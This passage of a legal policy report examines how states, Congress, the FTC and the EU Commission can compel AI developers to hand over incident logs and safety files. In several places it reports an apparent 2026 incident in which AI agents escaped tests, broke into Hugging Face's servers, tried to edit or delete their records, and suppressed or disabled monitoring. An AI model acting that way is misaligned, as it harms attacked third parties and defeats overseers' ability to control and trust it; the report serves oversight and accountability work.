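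California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report on safety but not to undergo an audit. Under the law, as summarised in Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a large developer must publish a risk framework and follow it. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A large developer that fails to report, or breaks its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

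Under these duties, the state receives information without having to ask for it, which helps when officials do not know that a problem exists. But the developer writes the summaries and incident reports, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to demand the logs behind them. An official who doubts a summary has to use a different law.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's law, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and must write more detailed frameworks. Cooley adds that large developers must register, name contacts for officials, and help pay for the scheme. New York does not require audits either.

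The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California and Illinois, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. As far as is publicly known, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody. It might still count, because both states also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and many of the agents tried to edit or delete their records. In Illinois, though, the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer's lawyers could dispute whether the attack met any of these conditions. These laws were written for losses of control, but they may not have required a report of the best-known one so far.

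### Staff who know about a file

Both states protect employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. An engineer who tells the attorney general about an undisclosed log can help officials write a better demand. California also protects employees in other jobs who report violations.

Whistleblower protection depends on whom the employee tells. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or supervisors or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes an outside auditor. From 2028, an Illinois engineer could be the best source for a state-required audit and still have no protection under the Act for speaking to the auditor. Other employment laws might help, but few engineers would want to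 test them in court. Adding auditors to the list would be a simple amendment, and the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that it is worth making.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

Two further California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026, concern AI auditors and certifiers. In the versions legislators considered in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers that chose certification some protection in lawsuits, while AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow independence rules. Both dealt mainly with who may audit or certify, and much less with what a developer must show auditors or certifiers.

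Voluntary certification can still give access to files, because a certifier can reject an applicant that withholds its incident log. A developer that wants the certificate's legal protection would then have to choose between disclosing the log and going without that protection. But a developer with something serious to hide can decline to apply. Enrolment rules for auditors help with a different problem, auditors who are too lenient with developers, because the state can remove them from its register. Lawmakers often rewrite bills before the final vote, so anyone relying on either measure should check that its final text includes an access clause and a penalty for breaching it.

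### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill, so developers don't have to obey it yet. Its July 2026 text has two levels of outside scrutiny. The lower level would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would hire an annual compliance auditor, much as in Illinois, but the auditor would get "timely" access to staff and systems as well as records.

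The upper level applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These developers would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, so a developer that followed its own framework could still fail if the framework was weak. The verifier would report at least every six months.

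The verifier's access rights are the best in any of these texts. The developer would have to hand over unredacted records on request, and its security rules would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove anything before the government saw it. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. The Commerce Department and the US attorney general could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The developer and verifier would have to keep both for five years.

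Refusing the verifier would itself be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. The verifier still could not sue, but it could refer the refusal to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had joined the scheme. They could ask a court to impose the penalty and order compliance, which would open the file. Illinois gives the verifier no official channel for its complaint and gives officials no such remedy.

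The bill also requires an under secretary of commerce to review a redaction within 30 days if an official thinks the developer has cut too much from a verifier's public report. The under secretary may read the full report privately. This review is quicker than a lawsuit, and the developer does not decide whether its own redaction is justified.

The lower level has two conflicting clauses. One lets the Commerce Department see the compliance audit report only with redactions. The other requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts, which should include that report. A developer would surely rely on the first clause, so the sponsors should say which one prevails.

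The upper level also depends on the government's cooperation. A developer's duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than one year after the department licenses a verifier that can take on clients. An administration could therefore postpone the duty indefinitely by licensing no one, without repealing anything.

### Federal law against state law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with six sponsors. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

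The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the Illinois, California and New York laws. Illinois could lose its audit rule before the first audit, and a developer below the federal thresholds might then face no audit. For example, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years could come under the Illinois rule but not the federal one.

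The sponsors may drop this approach. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of changes that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released a full new text by the end of the month. Such a federal floor would be better for inspectors, but someone would have to decide which law protects more. Illinois's law covers some companies that the bill does not, while the bill gives its auditors better access, so a court might have to compare the two clause by clause.

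The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some of them. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Neither step repeals a state law, but a developer could use the same arguments to refuse an Illinois auditor in 2028.

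The July bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place. A state attorney general could therefore still investigate an AI developer under consumer-protection law, using the powers described below, and enforce that law against it.

### Subpoenas from attorneys general

A state attorney general who suspects unlawful conduct can usually demand records before filing a lawsuit. In California, the demand is an investigative subpoena. A company that objects can try to negotiate the scope of the demand. If it still refuses, the attorney general can ask a state court to order compliance. The judge considers roughly whether the investigation is within the attorney general's authority, whether the demand is clear enough to follow, and whether the records are relevant. A company that disobeys a court order to comply risks punishment for contempt of court.

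A subpoena has an advantage over an audit request because it can describe records by subject. An official can ask for "all documents concerning agents that left a test environment" without knowing how many files exist or what the company calls them. The demand would cover an undisclosed model if its agents had escaped, though the company might not search its files honestly.

California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for safety files in 2026. The state says the company's answers were thin and redacted. If that is true, the state had a right to the records but didn't actually get them. It would have needed a judge's order to obtain them, and in November it filed a lawsuit, which gives it another way to seek one.

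### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. Its usual tool is a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. The recipient can ask the commission to cancel or narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, because the demand itself carries no fine.

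Such a demand must relate to a possible violation. A developer's incident log might qualify if the developer had told customers that its tests were secure, since the log could show whether this was true. If the log only showed a worrying new ability in a model that the developer had never described to anyone, it would be harder to connect to deception.

The FTC can also order companies to file special reports without accusing them of wrongdoing. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to report on their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of incident logs would let the agency compare developers, but it would be too slow to stop the release of a dangerous model.

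The FTC is currently investigating AI developers, but an investigation is not a finding that any of them broke the law. The agency must generally keep what it collects confidential, though it can share material with state law enforcement under certain conditions. Independent auditors do not get direct access to the files the FTC obtains.

### Subpoenas from Congress

Congressional committees can demand records when they are considering legislation or overseeing how existing laws work. They do not need to suspect an offence, so they can ask about a model's worrying abilities even when the FTC cannot. They can also publish what they receive, which helps the public but makes it risky to send them instructions for defeating a safeguard.

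Much depends on who controls the congressional committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. The chairs may not keep these promises, and the committees may compete for the work. The likely House speaker had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

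A company that defies a committee's subpoena may face no consequences for a long time. The full chamber can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and may decline if the administration sides with the company. The Senate can instead use a statute that lets it ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. The House has no equivalent statute and has to authorise its own lawsuit. House subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends, so a company that receives one late in a term can sometimes delay until it expires.

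### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The state claims that the company created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on SB 53 or any other AI statute. Florida had also used its ordinary trade practices law to sue OpenAI over harm to users, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

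Some of the facts California cites come from OpenAI. The company announced in July that its AI had used stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI also said in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety, and ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the July attack. A court must decide these claims, and it would need to see what happened in each of the roughly 80 incidents the state cites before it could say how many were serious or unlawful. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports since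 the attack.

Attorney General Rob Bonta also says that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. The state is therefore suing partly to find out their extent. A plaintiff often has to file before seeing the defendant's internal records, and the defendant has some protection because a judge can dismiss claims that lack enough detail.

If California's lawsuit against OpenAI goes ahead, the state can use discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state accuses OpenAI of building agents without adequate "safeguards and monitoring". Monitoring logs, test plans and messages about earlier escapes are therefore relevant, and the state can request them. If OpenAI objects, a judge decides whether it must hand them over.

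A judge in a civil case can impose stronger remedies than an Illinois penalty. The judge can order a party to produce files and, if it refuses, make it pay the other side's legal costs. If the party keeps disobeying, the judge can treat a disputed fact as proven against it or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case against it. For example, if OpenAI refused to produce the logs from a particular week, the judge could tell the jury to assume that monitoring failed that week, so withholding the logs would no longer protect the company. OpenAI would also have to preserve relevant records while the case continued.

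Discovery can take years, and the parties may settle before the state has read much. Courts commonly issue protective orders that keep trade secrets and security details out of public view. These orders usually let each side's experts read the material, so a researcher from an auditing organisation could see OpenAI's files if California hired them as an expert. But the researcher would be working for one side and could not put what they learned in a public audit.

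A judgment or settlement could give an auditor more lasting access. The FTC's data security settlements often require a company to hire an outside assessor for many years, give the assessor relevant material, and not misrepresent facts to it. If the company breaks those terms, the FTC can seek civil penalties in court. California has asked for an order that would change how OpenAI operates, and such an order could include a similar requirement. California would first have to win the case or persuade OpenAI to settle, but after that OpenAI could not end the assessor's access by declining to renew a contract.

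## Using the EU AI Act to obtain a developer's safety files

California needs a judge to force OpenAI to open its files, but the European Commission, the European Union's executive, does not have to go to court before demanding a developer's files or fining it for refusing. Its powers come from the AI Act and cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work. The four main powers are to request information (*Article 91*), evaluate a model (*Article 92*), require changes (*Article 93*) and impose fines (*Article 101*), and the Commission's pages for these articles give the current wording.

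The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market (a "provider"), wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have the same duties in Europe as a French developer. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

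### The documents a provider must keep

Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers must also inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

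Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses this risk. According to the European Commission, these developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

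These rules guarantee that some safety files exist, but providers write the required documentation knowing that a regulator may read it, so it will probably look more like a detailed system card than like the messages staff exchanged after a test went wrong. The Commission can get those messages only by asking for them.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office its risk management framework within five business days of confirming it. The signatory also sends a Model Report on each new model, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

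The Model Report explains why the provider considers the model safe enough to release. It includes evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Samples are better than a table of scores because officials can check whether they agree with how the answers were scored, though they have to trust the provider to draw the samples fairly.

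Signatories also report serious incidents without waiting for a request. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law that applies to the signatory requires redactions. A signatory can remove trade secrets, and details that would weaken its safeguards if made public, only from the summary it publishes. Illinois officials, by contrast, get the redacted version of an audit report.

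Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta still has every duty in the Act and must show the AI Office by other means that it complies. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that non-signatories could expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office would know less about their methods. A provider that refuses to sign avoids the Code's automatic deliveries, but the Commission can still demand information and access.

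The Act does not list breaking the Code as a punishable failure, but the Commission takes a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. If a signatory sends an incomplete Model Report, the Commission can formally request the missing material under Article 91, and ignoring that request is punishable.

### Requesting information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents required by Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not have to suspect a violation first. An incident log would often qualify, since it could show whether the provider had reduced the risks it described. The AI Office may talk to the provider before sending a request but doesn't have to.

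The request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's work. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets or other intellectual property, whereas OpenAI's contract with Apollo does. To resist a request, a provider would have to argue that the request went beyond what was necessary or breached some other legal right.

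Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Suppose the AI Office asks for every incident in which agents disabled their monitoring. A provider with 80 such incidents searches only one of its two databases and reports 60. The Commission could fine it for a negligent omission without proving that anyone meant to hide the other 20, but it would first have to discover that they existed.

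### The representative in Europe

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The AI Office can address its demands to this representative instead of the provider, so an American developer cannot claim that nobody in Europe was authorised to receive them.

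The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and keeps a copy available to officials for ten years after the model's release, according to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. So part of the safety file is in Europe even if the developer's servers are elsewhere. But the copy covers only the required documentation, and the representative may never have seen an incident log.

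Article 54 requires the representative to resign and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking its duties. For example, a representative that noticed a provider had deleted pages from an answer would have to report it. This could help officials detect a missing record, but the provider chooses the representative, which would lose a client by resigning. Article 101 allows fines on providers but does not mention representatives.

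### Evaluating the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers to its information requests are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, it does not need to have requested information first. In both cases, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

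Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also lets the European Commission order access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and its internal state while it runs. The order can cover every level of access that the provider's employees have. This resembles the employee-like access that Altman promised outside evaluators, except that a provider can be fined for refusing the Commission.

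The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can make it switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could see which weaknesses the evaluators were testing and prepare its defence before they had finished.

Article 92 covers a model and the systems around it, but not the developer's other records. An evaluator working on the developer's infrastructure might see monitoring logs, but the Commission would have to use Article 91 to request board minutes or emails about a release. Neither article requires the developer's staff to sit for interviews.

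### Who can evaluate for the Commission

Whenever the Commission can evaluate a model, it can appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The experts can use the access the Commission has ordered for the evaluation. They gain no right of access of their own, and they can return to check whether the developer has fixed a problem only if the Commission arranges it.

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or choose other experts through an open call. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which have agreements with OpenAI. The implementing regulation does not automatically disqualify them, but the people who know most about a developer's internal systems may struggle to show they are independent of the industry.

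A provider can object in writing to an expert's appointment but cannot veto it, whereas OpenAI had a veto in its pilot with Transluce. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

### Whether officials can enter the building

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation gives Commission officials the power to enter a developer's premises to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can only demand records and access to the models.

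Amendments of July 2026, however, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave the AI Office much stronger powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Systems are the products that people use, as opposed to the models inside them. GPT-6 Astra is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's models. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared a draft of the Office's inspection powers with those in competition law.

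| Power | Over a general-purpose model | Over a system built on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records | Yes | Yes, if the AI Office makes the demand by formal decision |
| Technical access | Can include weights, source code and infrastructure | The AI Office can order access and explanations |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, business premises in the EU, with police help if necessary |
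| Question staff | No power to compel interviews | Yes, during an inspection |
| Order the company to preserve records | No express power | Yes |
| Penalties for refusal | A fine | A fine, and daily penalties until the company complies |

The AI Office might find a model's safety files while inspecting a system. Officials can copy records relevant to their inspection, and they may use what they collect for the purposes of the Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. If they found an incident log during a genuine inspection of ChatGPT, for example, they could probably use it to enforce those rules.

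This would still be an unreliable way to get the log. Officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, so the company could object if they used a check on how a chatbot labels its images as a pretext to search for model files. Officials can also enter only premises in the EU, and an American developer probably keeps most of its sensitive records in the United States. The amendments also allow remote inspections, but they do not specify whether officials can make staff in a European office open files stored in California.

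### Requiring changes and imposing fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure.

The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider could try to delay that request by refusing access for the evaluation. But the refusal is punishable, and Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

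The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act. Refusing to hand over a file might establish the violation, but the Commission would still need evidence of the urgent risk.

Under *Article 93*, a provider may also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. An outside assessor could get lasting access if the provider included it in these commitments. The Commission could then reopen the case if the provider broke them.

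The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, 3% would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the violation, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one late document.

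Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to act. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

A single fine puts less pressure on a developer than a penalty that grows every day. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines, so the Commission would have difficulty charging a provider for each extra day it withheld a model's incident log. For AI systems, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $2.7 million a day for the same $20 billion developer.

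The threat of losing the European market may therefore matter more than the fine. But a developer willing to stop selling a model there could still refuse to disclose a log from its safety file, after paying any fine it had incurred.

### What the Commission must keep secret

The Act gives the Commission broad access partly because it restricts what officials can do with the files. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure what they receive, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also forbid officials from disclosing professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. Appointed experts must accept similar duties and show that they have adequate security.

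A provider can mark parts of its documents as confidential once proceedings begin, but the Commission can require it to justify each claim and supply a version that others may read. If the provider doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. After giving the provider a week to object, the Commission can also override a claim if there is a stronger interest in disclosure.

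These rules may give a competitor's advisers limited access to information a developer submits. Suppose one developer gives the Commission test results that become evidence against another. The accused company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file under strict conditions, but they cannot show the confidential parts to the company's employees. Any of these advisers who joins the company within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission.

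Confidentiality makes broad access easier to justify, but it also limits who benefits. An auditor hired in Illinois has no right to the files the Commission obtains, and the public may learn little about them.

### Models outside the European market

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, except testing in real-world conditions. Providers' duties begin when they first make a model available on the EU market, but some of the most worrying safety files concern models that a company never sells, such as the research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

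The Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely inside a company is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that an internal model that helps train or monitor a commercial one is essential to it. It could also request an internal model's incident log as evidence about a commercial model if the two shared safeguards. Both arguments are reasonable, but a developer could dispute them, and the Commission would first have to know that the internal model existed.

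Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches evidently did not give the EU earlier warning. OpenAI may have had no duty to report, since the Code's incident rules mainly cover models on the EU market.

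The Commission held earlier talks with Anthropic in spring 2026 about access to Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. The Act had imposed duties on providers since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026. It therefore had to negotiate, much as the UK institute does, and Anthropic could set conditions without risking a fine for refusing access. The Commission can now order access to a model on the EU market. A developer that keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe may still be able to insist on negotiation.

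### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

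Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in Europe, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title was unfortunate because, under the new rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a false or misleading reply. Article 91 has no such voluntary category. It requires the provider of a model to supply the information, and Article 101 makes failure to do so punishable. A company that ignored its letter would be taking a serious risk, but its lawyers could argue that the title led it to believe a reply was optional. The Commission could prevent this argument by stating in each letter that the provider must answer.

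The Commission has also faced pressure over whether to penalise companies that do not cooperate. Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other groups urged it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A developer that expects the Commission to avoid another such dispute may worry less about the maximum fine.

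It is not publicly clear whether any provider has refused to answer the August requests. The Commission might keep a refusal confidential while it investigated, and outsiders do not know which safety files it asked for. Even a fine might not become public, because Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the board of member states about fines where appropriate but does not itself require publication.

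## Answering a developer's legal objections

A developer that receives a binding demand for its safety files will probably hand over some of them and object to the rest. In the United States, it can argue that a record is a confidential communication with its lawyers, that the record contains trade secrets, or that the demand is an unreasonable search. Each argument is sound for some records, so lawmakers can't simply abolish them. But all three cover less than companies tend to claim, and courts already have ways to let someone other than the company decide how far each one applies.

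In the United States, a developer cannot withhold an incident log merely because it contains evidence of an offence, since courts there do not extend the right against self-incrimination to companies.

### When privilege covers an internal investigation

After an AI agent escapes from a test, the developer's lawyers may lead the investigation. They interview engineers, collect logs and write a report on what went wrong. The report may be the best account of the incident, but the developer can often refuse to show it to a regulator, because attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice.

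The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug company Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and the company's lawyers interviewed 86 employees. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), then demanded the answers and the lawyers' notes.

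A lower court thought privilege covered only what senior managers had told the lawyers. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior staff often know the facts a lawyer needs to give good advice. By the same reasoning, privilege would cover an engineer's account of a failed monitor if management had asked the engineer to give it to the company's lawyers so they could advise the company.

The Court also protected the lawyers' notes under the "work product" doctrine, which covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain such material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and no other practical way to get the equivalent. The Court required a much stronger reason to release interview notes that reveal a lawyer's thinking.

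Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the people its lawyers had interviewed, and the IRS had already questioned about 25 of them. An AI regulator could likewise question the engineers and demand the monitoring logs, which existed before any lawyer asked for them. It could not demand the lawyers' notes just because they contain facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former Colorado deputy sheriff who mistakenly made this argument when she sought the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her disability claim.

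This compromise works best for an inspector who can question staff. The Illinois audit law gives auditors a right only to materials, and the European Commission cannot compel a model developer's staff to give interviews. If employees described an important event only to the company's lawyers, these inspectors might have no other way to learn about it.

Privilege can also cover investigations that the law requires. Kavanaugh (2014), then an appeals judge in Washington, ruled in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* on Harry Barko's demand for investigation files from the defence contractor KBR. Barko had worked for KBR and accused it of defrauding the US government in wartime Iraq. The trial judge read the files privately and ordered their release, partly because defence regulations had required KBR to investigate anyway. The appeals court reversed this order, holding that privilege applies if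 legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even if non-lawyers conduct the interviews on the lawyers' behalf.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the trial judge then found on other grounds that KBR had waived privilege, by using the files to prepare a witness and by mentioning the investigation in a court motion, and that Barko had a substantial need for some of the contents. *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Wilkins, 2015) overturned the trial judge again, ten years after Barko filed his complaint.

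A law that only requires developers to investigate incidents may therefore leave inspectors with very little to read. Lawmakers should separately require developers to write a factual record of each incident, with the time, the systems involved and the staff's response, and to give it to the inspector. A developer could hardly claim that it wrote such a record in confidence for its lawyers.

Other courts are less generous to companies. The federal appeals court that covers California looks at a communication's primary purpose, and in 2021 declined to adopt the Washington court's broader test. In the Capital One case, the judge ruled against the bank because it would have commissioned much the same breach report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also doesn't apply if a client used its lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud.

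State courts follow their own rules on privilege. Illinois still limits it mainly to a company's decision-makers and their close advisers, much as the lower court did in Upjohn. If the Illinois attorney general sued a developer in state court, the state might get an engineer's statement that a federal agency could not. But the judge would first have to decide whether Illinois law applied to a conversation between an engineer and a lawyer in San Francisco.

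### How sharing a file can waive privilege

A developer takes a risk when it cooperates with the government by showing it a privileged file. *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, had asked federal prosecutors to investigate a former employee who took documents from his files. The prosecutors sent him a subpoena and a letter promising not to share the documents with outsiders unless the law or a court required it. He handed over everything without redactions. DC Comics, which was suing him, then demanded the same documents.

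The court held that Toberoff's voluntary disclosure had waived the privilege against everyone, including DC Comics. The prosecutors' letter did not help him, because a promise about existing documents cannot encourage a client to be candid when first seeking advice. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) lists nine other federal appeals courts that had rejected "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a file to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. Only the Eighth Circuit had accepted it.

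A company that is compelled to hand over a file may keep its privilege. But Mondaq's *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* explains that a subpoena is not enough compulsion if the recipient faces no threat of punishment for contempt. Toberoff, the recipient in that case, also hurt his claim by not redacting the privileged passages when he could have.

This rule gives developers a reason to resist regulators they might otherwise help. Suppose customers are suing a developer over an agent's escape, and the developer's lawyers have written a frank report on the causes. If it gives the report to a regulator, the customers can probably get it too. If the developer objects until a judge orders it to comply, it can argue that it never gave up the privilege. Charnock and colleagues warn of a similar risk when developers show board minutes and incident reports to embedded evaluators.

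Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege, which courts usually treat as waived when a company shows legal advice to an outside auditor. In United States v. Deloitte (2010), the government wanted papers about possible tax litigation that Dow Chemical had shown to Deloitte, its independent auditor. The appeals court in Washington held that Dow had kept its work-product protection because Deloitte was neither Dow's opponent nor likely to pass the papers to one.

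An AI developer could rely on Deloitte if it showed an auditor its lawyers' assessment of an expected lawsuit. It would have a weaker argument if it showed the same document to a verifier under the proposed FRONTIER Act. That verifier would report to the government, so a court might decide that the verifier was likely to pass the document to an opponent.

### The auditor's own papers

Auditors have much less protection for their own analysis than lawyers do. In United States v. Arthur Young (1984), the IRS demanded papers in which an accounting firm had assessed whether its client, the oil company Amerada Hess, had set aside enough money for taxes. A lower court had protected the papers because it feared that companies would otherwise be less open with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for them. It reasoned that an independent auditor's main duty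 is to investors and the public, whereas a lawyer's is to the client.

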